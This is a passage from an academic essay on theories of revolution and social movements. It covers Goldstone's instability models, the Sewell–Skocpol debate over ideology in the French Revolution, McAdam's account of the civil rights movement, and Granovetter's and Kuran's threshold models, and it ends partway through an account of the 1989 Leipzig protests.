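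In a second line of work, Goldstone and seven co-authors published a global forecasting model in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2010. Using cases from 1955 to 2003, they compared countries two years before a civil war or a collapse of democracy with countries that stayed stable. Four factors were enough to tell the two groups apart with over 80 percent accuracy: regime type, infant mortality, whether neighbouring countries were at war, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. Regime type mattered most, and partial democracies split by factions were at the greatest risk.

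They concluded that political institutions predict instability better than economic conditions or demography do. That is awkward for demographic-structural theory, particularly as Goldstone was the lead author. But both findings can be true, because the PSI follows one country over decades, while the global model compares many countries at the same moment. Gradual population growth could matter a lot within one country over time but explain little of the difference between countries in a given year. Still, how a government is organized is a better guide to whether it is in danger this year than how fast its population has grown.

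Outbreaks are also rare, so most warnings from a model with 80 percent accuracy will be false. Suppose that 3 of 150 countries will have an outbreak in a given year, and that the model correctly classifies 80 percent of both the unstable and the stable countries. It will flag two or three countries that will have an outbreak and about 29 that won't, so only about one warning in thirteen will be correct.

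Later studies support the finding about regimes. In *Revolution and Democracy in the Twenty-First Century*, Korotayev, Zhdanov and colleagues (2025) found that governments between full autocracy and full democracy are more vulnerable to revolutionary upheaval than those at either extreme.

Other researchers have used machine learning, in which a program searches the data for patterns instead of relying on an equation the researcher chose beforehand. Ivan Chernomorchenko, Ilya Medvedev and Korotayev used it in a 2026 article in *Cross-Cultural Research* to rank the structural causes of armed and unarmed revolutionary upheavals in Asia and Africa between 1950 and 2022, according to HSE University's *A Study on the Factors of Revolutionary Destabilization*. For unarmed upheavals, Medvedev and Korotayev's *Towards Forecasting the Probability of Unarmed Revolutionary Destabilization Using Machine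 Learning Methods* lists a large population, high food inflation, a middling level of development, little oil income, a long-serving leader and, again, a regime between autocracy and democracy.

Such a ranking helps us decide what to watch, but it does not establish causes. High food inflation may cause protests, or it may be a sign that an already failing government has lost control of prices.

### Do economic shocks create openings?

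One way around this problem is to study economic shocks that no revolutionary could have caused. Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone did this in a 2011 *Econometrica* paper, using rainfall in sub-Saharan Africa, where many people live by farming. Dry years reduced incomes, and improvements in democratic institutions tended to follow. They estimated that a temporary 1 percent fall in income raised the probability of a transition to democracy by 1.3 percentage points. If this is right, a brief crisis can create an opening for political change even where the long-term pressures haven't changed.

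The evidence from export prices is less encouraging. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman reported in 2014 that swings in the world prices of a country's exports, even large swings in high-risk countries, had no effect on whether new conflicts broke out. Rising prices did make wars already under way shorter and less deadly. Bazzi and Blattman thought this was because governments with more revenue fought rebels better and people with higher incomes had less reason to join them.

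The two studies measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. A ruler frightened by unrest may hold an election, which counts as a democratic change even if nobody fought a war. But Bazzi and Blattman's result is evidence against the simple view that hard times start rebellions. Korotaev and Zhdanov report in *A Quantitative Analysis of Economic Factors of Revolutionary Destabilization* that armed uprisings are most likely in the poorest commodity-exporting countries during a recession with falling investment. Some of the causation may run the other way, since investors leave a country when they expect fighting.

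In the dispute between structural and voluntarist theorists, the price evidence suggests that economic trouble is seldom sufficient for a revolution unless somebody is in a position to use it. These average effects can't show whether economic trouble is necessary.

### The trigger, the date and the winner

Goldstone compares revolutions to earthquakes. Geologists know where the faults are and that stress builds up along them, but they can't say when a fault will slip. Similarly, he thinks we can measure whether a country is at high risk, but not whether or when a crisis will come. Turchin agrees that specific triggers are hard and perhaps impossible to predict. His example is the Tunisian fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab uprisings. He adds that social pressure itself causes many triggers, so one shouldn't take very long to occur in a country under strain.

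Turchin, Goldstone and Sergey Gavrilets have proposed to collect the kinds of event that set off past crises in vulnerable countries, so that observers would recognize the next such event. But these events are common. Police beat protesters and governments raise food prices every year in many countries, and most of those countries avoid a crisis.

Goldstone thinks the index is useful even if it can't predict when a crisis will come. He compares a country under high pressure to a man walking at random near the edge of a cliff. Nobody can predict when the man will fall, but he can always move away. When a country's PSI is about two standard deviations above its long-term average, Goldstone recommends that its rulers shift income towards workers, repair the state's finances and reduce corruption. So rulers can close an opening that they did not create, if they act in time. He worries that they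 often don't, because by then the rich are using the government to make themselves richer.

Their opponents may be able to raise the index. Turchin's measure of fiscal distress is debt multiplied by public distrust, so a campaign that doubled distrust would double the whole index even if the state's debts stayed the same. Distrust probably follows real failures most of the time, but it is still an opinion, so this structural index partly depends on something revolutionaries try to change.

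The PSI cannot predict who will win. It measures how many members of the elite are competing, but not whether they have formed a party, what they believe or whether any soldiers will follow them. In 1642 the king and Parliament faced the same prices, empty treasury and disappointed gentlemen, so the PSI for that year would have been the same if Charles had won the war.

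## What ideas do in a revolution: the Sewell–Skocpol debate

Neither Skocpol's chain of causes nor Goldstone's index includes what the people on each side believed. In *Ideologies and social revolutions* (1985), William Sewell, an American historian of France, praised Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* as a brilliant contribution but found its treatment of ideology inadequate. Quinn quotes him as calling her rejection of ideology an "extreme position".

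Skocpol had given ideas some role in her 1979 book. She wrote that creeds such as Jacobinism and Marxism-Leninism helped leaders from different backgrounds work together and gave them reasons to recruit ordinary people. But she denied that we could predict what believers would do in power from the content of their creed, because circumstances kept forcing them to do things they had not planned.

### Ideology as a structure

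Skocpol treated an ideology as a plan that a group writes and then tries to carry out. By that definition, her evidence against ideology as an explanation is good, since no revolutionary party got the society it had planned. Sewell meant something closer to a language. Nobody in particular invents it, everybody has to use it, and it limits what a person can say and still make sense to others. He called ideology "anonymous, collective, and constitutive of social order", where "constitutive" means that ideas are part of what holds an institution together. A French guild could stop outsiders from practising its trade because people accepted that the king could give a group its own law. If they stopped accepting this, the guild would lose its authority even if wages, prices and taxes stayed the same.

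Defined this way, ideology is part of the structure, since nobody in the struggle chose it. Sewell could therefore agree with Skocpol that revolutions are not the work of planners and still say that she had left out one of the structures.

By the 1770s educated French people were using two incompatible ways of talking about society. In the older one, society was made up of ranks and corporate bodies, each with its own privileges, under a king who ruled by God's will. In the one that came from the Enlightenment, society was made up of individuals with equal natural rights, and institutions were justified only if they were useful to the public. The king's ministers used both. In 1776 the finance minister, Turgot, abolished the guilds, arguing that every person has a natural right to work. The Parlement of Paris, the most important of the high courts, objected that such equality would destroy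 the monarchy. The king dismissed Turgot within months and restored most of the guilds.

Sewell largely accepted Skocpol's explanation of why the French crown ran out of money, but he doubted that it explained what happened next. The crown had repudiated part of its debt in 1770 and survived, so a financial crisis did not have to end in a new social order.

### The night of 4 August 1789

Sewell's best evidence is a single session of the National Assembly, the body that deputies to the Estates General had formed in June 1789. By late July peasants in much of France were attacking their lords' estates, and rumors that brigands were coming to destroy the harvest were spreading a panic known as the Great Fear. On the evening of 4 August the deputies met at Versailles to discuss how to restore order.

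The viscount of Noailles proposed that everyone should pay taxes on equal terms and that peasants should be able to buy their way out of feudal dues. The duke of Aiguillon, one of the richest landowners in the country, supported him. A group of deputies had planned this much beforehand. But then others began to stand up and renounce privileges that nobody had mentioned, and they continued until about two in the morning. Fiscal crisis and peasant revolt explain some of these concessions much better than others:

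| What the deputies gave up | Does peasant revolt explain it? | Does the fiscal crisis explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Feudal dues | Yes | No |
| The tithe, a church tax on harvests | Yes | No. The state soon had to pay the clergy itself |
| Tax exemptions of nobles and clergy | Partly | Yes |
| The sale of public offices | No | No. The state had to compensate the office-holders |
| Special rights of provinces and towns | No | Partly, since they complicated taxation |

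The first two rows favour the structural side. Pilbeam (2021) recounts how the British historian Alfred Cobban, drawing on the French historian Georges Lefebvre, argued that the peasants had dictated the abolition of dues and tithes. Lefebvre wrote that the middle class, which owned many of these rights, had "neither the time nor the desire" to attack them. The deputies' later actions support Lefebvre. The final decree of 11 August made peasants pay compensation for most of the dues. Most peasants refused, and in 1793 the government cancelled the remaining dues without compensation.

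The last two rows favour Sewell. The peasants burning estates were not protesting against judges buying their posts, and abolishing the sale of offices made the state's debts worse. Sewell argues that the deputies had come to see dues, offices and provincial rights as examples of one thing, privilege, which they could no longer justify. In the older language these were separate rights with separate histories, and a frightened assembly could have given up one and kept the rest.

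Rivalry between the deputies is another possible explanation. When the bishop of Chartres proposed abolishing the nobles' hunting rights, a duke is said to have responded by proposing an end to the clergy's tithe. Spite may well explain why a deputy proposed abolishing another group's privilege, but it does not explain why the assembly agreed that none of the privileges was worth defending. The peasants probably forced the deputies to concede something that week, but how much they conceded depended on the deputies' ideas.

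Sewell later gave more weight to chance, arguing in *Three Temporalities* (1990) for a sociology that treats history as a succession of largely contingent events. The fourth of August suits that approach, because the order in which people happened to speak seems to have mattered.

### Skocpol's cultural idioms

Skocpol's reply, *Cultural idioms and political ideologies in the revolutionary reconstruction of state power*, appeared alongside Sewell's article, and she reprinted both in a 1994 collection. She conceded that she had treated ideologies as deliberate blueprints and so had missed many of the ways ideas can affect a revolution. She had already begun to change her mind because the part that Shi'a Islam played in Iran in 1979 had forced her to "deepen my understanding of the possible role of idea systems" (quoted in *Skocpol on the 1979 revolution in Iran*, 2014).

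But she had "profound reservations" about Sewell's alternative, which she thought too anonymous. If a single ideology belongs to a whole society, it is hard to see who used it, against whom, or why they won. She therefore divided what Sewell had called ideology into two:

- A cultural idiom is a long-standing, widely shared way of talking about authority, which no single group designed and which no party owns.
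- An ideology is a set of arguments that identifiable people build and use in a particular political conflict.

People who build an ideology have to use the idioms around them, which can take their arguments in directions they did not intend. One such idiom in France in the 1780s was "the nation." In the summer of 1788 crowds cheered the Parlement of Paris for defending the nation against the king's ministers. In September the judges ruled that the Estates General should meet in its form of 1614, in which the nobles and clergy could outvote the commoners two to one. The judges' popularity collapsed, and pamphleteers began to write that the nation consisted of the commoners and that the judges were its enemies.

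The idiom explains why both appeals made sense to people who had never met the judges or the pamphleteers. It cannot explain why the crowds changed sides between August and October, because it stayed the same. To explain the change, we need the two ideologies and the ruling that discredited one of them. But a history of the pamphleteers alone would not explain why so many readers were ready to believe them.

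Each scholar took the position one would expect from the other. Skocpol, whose critics called her a structural determinist, asked historians to look for particular people making particular arguments, while Sewell defended an impersonal structure. I think her distinction is more useful, because a researcher can date an ideology and find its authors, whereas almost any event will fit an idea that everyone shares.

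### Before the breakdown

Goldstone asks when ideas matter. In his 1991 book, he gives them mainly a supporting role in the breakdown of the old regime and a leading role afterwards, in the struggle for power and the building of a new state. He thinks that before a breakdown, people produce new ideas mostly in response to the crisis.

Puritanism in England is a good test. Puritans were Protestants who wanted to rid the Church of England of its remaining Catholic practices, and many of them fought against Charles I. They had been active since the 1560s, about eighty years before the crown broke down in 1640. That favours Goldstone, since something present all along cannot by itself explain why the collapse came when it did. The movement's growth also had its own causes. A review of English histories in The New York Review of Books traces it to the failures of the Reformation and to the social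 disorder of Elizabeth I's reign, which created moral panic.

Charles had to recall Parliament because the Scots rebelled over the prayer book, which is a difficulty for Goldstone. He explains well why the crown was weak, and a solvent king with a united upper class could probably have paid for an army to defeat the Scots. But religious conviction produced the demand that the crown could not meet, and without that conviction Charles might have ruled for years more without Parliament.

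The evidence that ideas caused the breakdown in France is thin. The historian George Taylor studied the lists of grievances that voters drew up in the spring of 1789 and concluded in 1972 that the crisis had produced the revolutionary outlook, rather than resulted from it. Roger Chartier went further, claiming that the Revolution invented the Enlightenment, because the revolutionaries decided afterwards which writers had been their forerunners. In 1791, for example, they moved Voltaire's remains to the Panthéon, their temple to great men. A reviewer of Chartier's book in The New York Review of Books doubted this claim, but also warned against supposing that ideas turn directly into action.

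### During the struggle and the rebuilding

The case that ideas matter is stronger once the old authority has gone. The sociologist Ann Swidler argued in 1986 that people mostly act from habit in settled times, while explicit ideologies directly govern what they do in unsettled times. But she also argued that structural opportunities decide which of the competing ideologies survive.

England in the 1640s fits both halves of her argument. Competition for royal favour can explain why the gentry split, but several historians have found that religion predicts which side a gentleman chose in 1642 better than wealth does. Later in the decade the Levellers, radicals who wanted a much wider vote, won followers in Parliament's army through pamphlets and petitions. In May 1649 Oliver Cromwell, one of the army's commanders, used a larger force to put down a mutiny by soldiers who sympathized with them,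 and the movement soon faded.

Goldstone compares how states rebuilt after similar crises in the seventeenth century. In England, Puritans and their allies abolished the bishops, the House of Lords and the monarchy. The monarchy returned in 1660, but the English kept ideas and institutions that later critics could use against absolute rule. Ottoman and Chinese rulers blamed their troubles on departures from orthodoxy, so they tried to purify the old institutions. Goldstone thinks this difference helps explain why the West was later more open to change. But he also finds that relations between local classes changed more in the Ottoman Empire and China than in England, so ideas cannot account for how much upheaval followed a crisis. China was also conquered in 1644 by the Manchus, who founded the Qing dynasty, and that alone is reason to expect a different outcome there.

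France offers cleaner evidence because we can look at individual reforms. Wars and debts can explain why the revolutionaries raised taxes and conscripted soldiers, but not why they introduced a new calendar in 1793, with a ten-day week and years counted from the founding of the republic. The calendar brought in no money and annoyed workers, who got fewer days of rest. Napoleon dropped it at the end of 1805 but kept the departments, the uniform districts that had replaced the old provinces in 1790, because they made the country easier to govern. Swidler would lead us to expect this pattern, in which ideology produced both reforms and the needs of the state determined which one lasted.

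### Can anyone design a message?

If ideologies are deliberate, a clever enough author might write one that starts a revolution, but the French cases suggest that success also depends heavily on the moment and the speaker. When the Assembly of Notables resisted Calonne's reforms in 1787, he distributed a free printed attack on the tax privileges of the rich, hoping the public would press the Notables to give way. The public distrusted him, the Notables were furious, and the king dismissed him about a week later.

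In January 1789 Emmanuel Sieyès, a clergyman, published *What Is the Third Estate?*, a pamphlet that attacked the same privileges. He argued that the commoners, or Third Estate, were the whole nation and that the nobles were no part of it. The pamphlet was a great success, and in June the commoners' deputies adopted his motion and soon called themselves the National Assembly. Sieyès was a better writer than the one Calonne had used, but he also had a more favourable audience, because the royal bankruptcy had led the king to call elections and the judges had just discredited themselves.

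Sieyès could not control what he had started either. When the deputies abolished the tithe without compensation that August, he protested that they wanted to be free but did not know how to be just. Sewell wrote a book about Sieyès's pamphlet that places its ideas in their economic, social and political setting, according to Phenomenal World's introduction to an interview with him.

The Bolsheviks had a much more elaborate ideology, but most Russian peasants knew little of it. To win support in the villages, Lenin had to appeal to what villagers already believed. The land decree he issued on taking power in 1917 relied on demands that peasants had sent to the capital and the rival Socialist Revolutionaries had collected. When delegates complained that he had taken it from his opponents, he asked what that mattered. Marxism held the party together and later shaped what the party built, including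 the collective farms that peasants had not asked for.

Vague messages have an advantage in a revolution. Goldstone notes that when the French Revolution began, the only principle every side accepted was that disputes should be settled by appeal to "the will of the people". They could all accept it because each understood it differently, and they fought over its meaning once the king had lost power.

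But a patient group can try to change a society's idioms. In 1625 a group of London Puritans began raising money to buy rights to church incomes, which they used to pay preachers of their own choosing. Charles's government shut the scheme down in 1633, seven years before the crown's finances collapsed. The Puritans did not cause that collapse, but by 1640 they and their predecessors had been preaching for three generations. Parliament's leaders could therefore speak to congregations that already knew the argument.

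## Organization and opportunity: how movements turn grievances into action

The Puritans had money, preachers and a network of congregations as well as grievances. Groups with worse grievances have often done much less. In 1900 most Black people in the American South could not vote, and most of them farmed cotton in debt to a landlord. Their grandchildren had higher incomes and faced fewer lynchings, yet they built the mass civil rights movement of the 1950s and 1960s. If grievance alone produced protest, we would expect the earlier generation to have protested more.

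McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, doubted the theories of the 1960s that explained revolt by popular anger. Several studies they cited, including one of French unrest between 1830 and 1960, had found little or no link between deprivation and protest. They suggested assuming instead that every society has enough discontent to support a movement that is well organized and backed by an established elite group. They thought organizers could sometimes even create the grievance.

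Their example is Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly. The bill was already before Congress when the American Medical Association claimed that old people were not complaining about their care. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the main trade union federation, then organized old people to support the bill. Old people had surely needed help with their medical bills for years without forming such groups.

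### Who pays for a movement

McCarthy and Zald started from a puzzle that the economist Mancur Olson set out in 1965. If a movement wins a new law, people who stayed home benefit as much as those who marched, so each person has a reason to let others do the work even if everybody wants the law. To explain why some people act anyway, McCarthy and Zald looked at what reduces the burden of taking part and who bears it.

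McCarthy and Zald counted money, labour, facilities and legitimacy as resources. A church hall is a facility, and a bishop's endorsement gives a movement legitimacy. Some resources come from the people who stand to gain, and others from those whom McCarthy and Zald called conscience constituents, who support a cause without expecting to benefit from it, such as the northern white liberals who gave to the southern civil rights movement.

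McCarthy and Zald's resource mobilization theory explains how movements can grow when grievances have not. People spend on food and rent before they give to causes, so McCarthy and Zald expected movements to grow as people had more spare money and time. They attributed much of the growth in American movement organizations in the 1960s to increased giving by individuals, churches, foundations, businesses and the government. When prosperity faded in the 1970s, consumer groups had trouble raising funds.

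Goldstone's index implies the opposite, since falling relative wages raise it. Each view could be right about a different kind of conflict. A campaign with paid staff depends on donors who have money to spare, whereas villagers can burn a tax office without outside funding. McCarthy and Zald said they relied mainly on American organizations of the left, so their evidence concerns groups that lobby governments and is of little use for explaining groups that overthrow them.

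### What counts as an opportunity

A well-funded movement can still fail if the police arrest its leaders or nobody in power will listen. Charles Tilly's *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978) therefore treats opportunity separately from a group's interests and organization. Tilly divides opportunity into three parts: how much others make it harder or easier for the group to act, how much power the group already has, and whether it has a chance to make new gains or faces a threat to what it holds.

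The political scientist Sidney Tarrow made the idea more specific. Tarrow's *Power in Movement* lists five changes that encourage people to act, and cases from earlier revolutions illustrate most of them:

- Access to politics widens, as when Louis XVI called elections to the Estates General.
- Political alignments shift, so that parties compete for a group they used to ignore.
- The elite divides, as the French crown and the high courts did in the 1780s.
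- Influential people become allies of the challengers.
- The state represses less, as when the Petrograd garrison mutinied in February 1917.

Tarrow thought that a group with mild grievances and few resources might act when political opportunities appeared, while a group with deep grievances and plenty of resources might not act without them.

These changes do not all favour revolution. Wider access can give protesters what they want and leave the government stronger, as the Reform Act of 1832 probably did in Britain. An opportunity to win reforms is therefore different from a time when the government might fall.

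### McAdam's study of the civil rights movement

The most influential test of these ideas is Doug McAdam's *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency, 1930-1970* (1982). McAdam argued that a movement needs political opportunity, organizations that its own community controls, and "cognitive liberation", in which people stop seeing their situation as permanent and start to believe they can change it together. Oliver (2014) sets out McAdam's evidence chapter by chapter in *Reading and Lecture notes for social movements classes*.

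The sequence began when cotton prices fell, an insect called the boll weevil destroyed crops, and landlords needed fewer workers. The number of Black farm operators fell from 915,000 in 1920 to 267,000 in 1959. Many families moved north, where they could vote, and 87 percent of those who migrated between 1910 and 1960 settled in seven industrial states that usually decided presidential elections. Over those fifty years, the country's Black population grew by 92 percent, while the number of Black people voting for president grew by 800 percent. If Black voters had reversed their preferences in 1944 or 1948, the Democrats would have lost the presidency.

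The federal government became more helpful at about the same time. McAdam measured this partly by counting Supreme Court decisions in cases about race. Between 1876 and 1930 the court decided 23 of 53 in favour of Black rights, or 43 percent. Between 1931 and 1955 it did so in 68 of 75, or 91 percent.

Other families moved to southern cities, where they no longer depended on a landlord. City churches were larger and richer than rural ones, and could pay educated ministers. Black colleges grew, especially after 1940, and so did the southern branches of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which had been challenging segregation in court. Of 35 NAACP leaders, 30 had jobs that white people did not control. Between 1955 and 1960, these churches, colleges and NAACP branches started half of the movement's recorded actions, and another 24 percent followed directly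 from those.

McAdam's evidence for cognitive liberation is weaker. In a 1947 survey, 75 percent of Black respondents thought that a son would have a better chance of success than they had, compared with 62 percent of white respondents. These answers show hope, but people can be hopeful without believing that protest would work. In 1963 about half of Black respondents said they would march or join a sit-in, but by then the movement was already at its height.

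McAdam also tested the rival explanations. Measures of deprivation did not closely track the amount of protest from year to year. Outside donations rose after protest had increased, which suggests that the donors in McCarthy and Zald's theory rewarded the movement rather than started it.

The movement's decline after 1965 roughly reversed the sequence. By 1968, 97 percent of Black voters supported the Democratic candidate, so neither party had to compete for them. Movement organizations quarrelled, optimism fell, and white voters turned against the movement after riots in northern cities.

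In *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement*, McAdam (1999) finds gaps in his earlier account and gives much more weight to the Cold War. Franklin Roosevelt won by a landslide in 1936 but would not back a law against lynching. Harry Truman, a weaker president with more to lose among white southerners, ordered the desegregation of the armed forces in 1948. McAdam thinks the main difference was that Truman's diplomats were warning that Soviet propaganda exploited American racism. He also concludes that he had taken the churches too much for granted. Many Black ministers were conservative and taught their congregations to expect their reward in heaven, so activists had to persuade them that a church was a proper place to organize protest.

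### Does "opportunity" fit any success?

In *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine* (1999), the sociologists Jeff Goodwin and James Jasper call the political opportunity approach close to circular and argue that its defenders face a dilemma. If opportunity means whatever allows people to act together, then movements need opportunities by definition, since a movement consists of people acting together. If it means a short list of conditions like Tarrow's, the list fails to explain many movements, and researchers add to it until it does. One scholar counted President Reagan's policy blunders in Central America as an opportunity for the peace movement that opposed those policies, which made the movement's grievance its opportunity too.

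Some movements grew while their opportunities were shrinking. The gay rights movement took off after the Stonewall riot in New York in June 1969, a few months after Richard Nixon's administration replaced a more liberal one. In Nicaragua, indiscriminate violence by the Somoza dictatorship at first drove more people into the opposition, which overthrew it in 1979. Koopmans, a sociologist more sympathetic to the idea that movements depend on opportunities, acknowledges that repression encourages protest in some studies and discourages it in others.

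Goodwin and Jasper later edited *Contention in Context*, a book that tested the theory on several dozen movements. The case table in Appendix A lists none of the four standard opportunities for ACT UP, the American AIDS protest group, which formed after a hostile Supreme Court ruling. The movement against Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines, who fell in 1986, had two of the four, although repression was increasing.

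Tarrow replied in *Regress and Progress in the Study of Contentious Politics* that his critics had drawn a caricature. He had a point about the best work in the field. McAdam cites votes and court rulings from before the mass protests, so he did not infer the opportunity from the movement's success. Meyer and Minkoff (2004) recommend separating a government's general openness from its openness to a particular group, which makes claims about opportunity easier to test.

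But even McAdam's best measure depends partly on the movement. The NAACP's lawyers chose many of the cases that reached the Supreme Court, and good lawyers bring cases they expect to win. Some of the rise from 43 to 91 percent may be due to their skill rather than a friendlier court.

Goodwin and Jasper's other complaint, that the theory confuses a state's capacity for repression with its decision to use it, matters more for revolutions. The United States government has far more force available than it did a century ago, but it is less likely to send troops to massacre strikers. Tilly's phrase "unable or unwilling" also conflates the two.

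### Can organization hold a revolt back?

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward objected to resource mobilization on different grounds. In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), they studied the movements of unemployed and industrial workers in the 1930s and the later civil rights and welfare rights movements. They concluded that what the poor win in American politics, "they win by mass defiance" (quoted in Dissent's *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*).

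Piven and Cloward thought that mass unrest is brief and that organizers tend to waste it by signing up members and raising funds. Officials are glad to recognize an organization that can calm people down, but once the unrest has passed, the organization has little to bargain with. This is plausible given McCarthy and Zald's own assumption that a movement organization, once formed, acts as though its survival comes first.

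Evidence from the civil rights movement partly supports the argument. Outside donors preferred moderate groups, and two of the more militant organizations, the Congress of Racial Equality and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, collapsed when donors withdrew. But the movement grew out of churches and colleges, so organization itself did not hold it back. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, accepts that disruption wins concessions but rejects the view that formal organization must hinder it. The source of funding probably matters, since a church funded by its members' offerings has less reason to please outsiders.

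The evidence from Russia in 1917 is also mixed. No party directed the February revolution, which fits Piven and Cloward's argument, but the October revolution depended on a disciplined party.

### Can one movement create the next one's opportunity?

Tarrow wrote that people respond to opportunities "and then, through collective action, create new ones." If he is right, earlier activists may have created the opportunity a movement uses.

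In 1941 Black leaders threatened a mass march on Washington, and President Roosevelt banned discrimination in the defence industries to prevent it. In the 1930s the NAACP won a case that required Missouri to admit a Black student to its law school or provide a separate law school. Southern states then spent more on Black colleges to keep their universities white, and students from those colleges later led the civil rights sit-ins.

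In the early 1960s the civil rights movement provoked crises. McAdam found that white violence tended to rise about a month after the movement stepped up its protests. The Kennedy administration preferred to stay out, but the violence forced it to intervene. The activists did not have to defeat the southern state governments alone, because they could draw in the stronger federal government.

Protest can also create opportunities for a movement's enemies. Goldstone (2004) therefore argues that we should study movements alongside their allies, their opponents and the wider public. During the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, which began in December 1955, the city's White Citizens' Council grew from 800 members to at least 13,000.

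Later movements may need less political opportunity than the first. McAdam doubts that most movements inspired by an earlier one had any new political opportunity. They could copy its methods, and its success could raise their supporters' hopes even if the government was as strong as before. Goodwin and Jasper take this as evidence against political opportunity theory, since most movements follow others. It also supports the voluntarist side, because the later movements depended much more on what earlier activists had done than on a change in the state.

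Structural theories better explain the first movement in such a series. Black activists did not cause the fall in cotton prices or the Cold War. Without northern votes and worried diplomats, a president might have ignored violence in Alabama, as earlier presidents had ignored lynching.

Two bus boycotts suggest how much timing mattered. Black residents of Baton Rouge, Louisiana, boycotted the city's buses in June 1953, accepted a compromise after about a week, and attracted little national attention. The Montgomery boycott used much the same method but began after the Supreme Court had ruled against segregated schools in 1954, and it became famous. McAdam argues that Montgomery owed its importance to the national conflict already under way. A voluntarist can instead credit Montgomery's leaders, who held out for more than a year.

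## Why crowds grow suddenly and soldiers stop obeying: thresholds and hidden opinions

Montgomery's churches gave Black residents a place to agree on a boycott and to see how many neighbours would stick to it. People who live under a dictatorship rarely have such a place. Many of them might march if thousands of others did, but not alone, so each has to guess what the rest will do. A government can stay in power for decades because people expect others to stay home, and it can fall within weeks when that expectation changes.

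In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each member of a crowd a threshold, the share of the others who must already be rioting before that person joins. Each rioter's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so people with little to lose from an arrest have low thresholds.

In Granovetter's example, a hundred people stand in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person at 1. Those two bring in the person at 2, and eventually all hundred are rioting. If the person at 1 is replaced by another person at 2, the same window breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends. Granovetter points out that newspapers would blame a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

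The average threshold is also a poor guide to how many people will riot. Granovetter modeled crowds whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25. With a narrow spread, no more than about six people rioted. Once the standard deviation passed about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly a hundred, though the average was still 25.

Chance also affects who is in the square. Suppose a whole city has the evenly spaced thresholds of the first example, and crowds of a hundred gather at random. About 37 percent of these crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14 percent will contain exactly one person with a threshold of 0 and nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half the crowds will produce at most one rioter, while others will produce much larger riots. A historian comparing two such days might attribute the difference to grievances, even though the city's grievances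 were the same on both.

### Ten people and one nudge

Granovetter took thresholds as given. The economist Timur Kuran asked where they come from and why governments can't see them. He explained both by preference falsification, which means hiding one's real political views because showing them is dangerous. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) assumes that people weigh what they gain from being on good terms with the stronger side against the discomfort of pretending. They ignore their own effect on who governs, since one person hardly matters. The people who hate the government most find pretending hardest, so they are the first to switch as the opposition grows.

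In *Now out of Never* (1991), an article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, Kuran uses a group of ten people with these thresholds, in percent:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The person at 0 protests alone, because one protester is 10 percent of the group and nobody else will join at 10 percent. Now suppose that one of the two people at 20 has a bad encounter with a policeman, and her threshold falls to 10. She joins, which makes 20 percent. The other person at 20 then joins, which makes 30 percent and brings in the person at 30, and so on up to the person at 80, until nine of the ten are protesting.

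A good speech could have had the same effect as the policeman, but only because of how the other thresholds were arranged. Suppose another group has one person at 0, eight at 30 and one at 100. Their average threshold is 34, against 47 in Kuran's group, so on average they are readier to protest. A speaker who lowers one person's threshold from 30 to 20 still adds no protesters, because the one person already marching is only 10 percent of the group. But if the speaker persuaded two of the eight to march regardless of what others did, nine people would end up marching.

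The arrangement of thresholds is mostly structural. It depends on how harshly the police punish dissent and how many people rely on the state for a job, which no speaker can change quickly. But people can shift it through years of preaching or pamphleteering, as the Puritans seem to have done in England before 1640.

In his fuller 1989 model, Kuran compares governments that face no public opposition. In one case, a revolution starts only if people come to expect that more than half the country supports the opposition. In another, the opposition can reward its followers better, perhaps with foreign money, and the tipping point falls to 20 percent. Both countries look equally calm, so an observer could easily mistake the fragile government for the safe one.

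Kuran also works out what each kind of change can do:

- Growing private discontent makes a country easier to tip but cannot start a revolution by itself, because even people who hate the government lose by shouting alone.
- A sudden rise in the opposition's expected size can start a revolution, but only in a country that is already close to tipping.
- A change in the rewards and punishments for taking sides can bring a country close to tipping and can also start the revolution.

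He thinks weaker punishment explains much of what happened in France in 1789, where the king's officials had lost the will to repress.

Revolutionary leaders can publicize hidden discontent, change people's private opinions, and make it safer or more rewarding to join the opposition. Friedrich Engels claimed that if Napoleon had not existed, someone else would have taken his place. Kuran disagrees, because nobody knows how gifted leaders arise, and a gifted leader might join the government and save it. But he also thinks that several generations of talented revolutionaries can fail because too few people are ready to follow them.

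Publicizing what people really think can backfire. If they learn that fewer of their neighbours agree with them than they had hoped, they will stay at home. Agitators tend to be busiest where people are already willing to follow, so their activity before an uprising doesn't prove that they caused it.

### Leipzig, autumn 1989

East Germany is the best-known test of these ideas. In June 1953, half a million people joined a revolt that the government put down with the help of Soviet tanks. According to *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997), the country had no mass demonstrations for the next 36 years.

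Protestant churches were among the few places where critics could meet. Berliner Zeitung (2025) describes how they gave rooms to environmental and peace groups, including ones with no religious purpose. St. Nicholas Church in Leipzig had held prayers for peace since 1982. On Monday 25 September 1989, police blocked the roads from the church to the market, so people leaving the service went another way, met others waiting in the side streets, and marched with them along the ring road. The Runde Ecke museum's *September 25, 1989* puts the crowd at about 5,000 and adds that the surprised police did not intervene. The police had probably made the march larger by blocking the roads.

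A week later, up to 20,000 people marched, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 2, 1989*. The march of 9 October was the most dangerous. East Germany's parliament had approved of the Chinese government's killing of protesters in Beijing that June, and many people in Leipzig feared the same would happen there. About 70,000 came anyway, according to Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall*. The acting party chief in Leipzig could not get a clear order from Berlin in time, and the security forces let the march pass.

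The crowd estimates for later in October come from European History Online's *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig, 1989* and German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*, and the estimate for the November peak comes from Lohmann.

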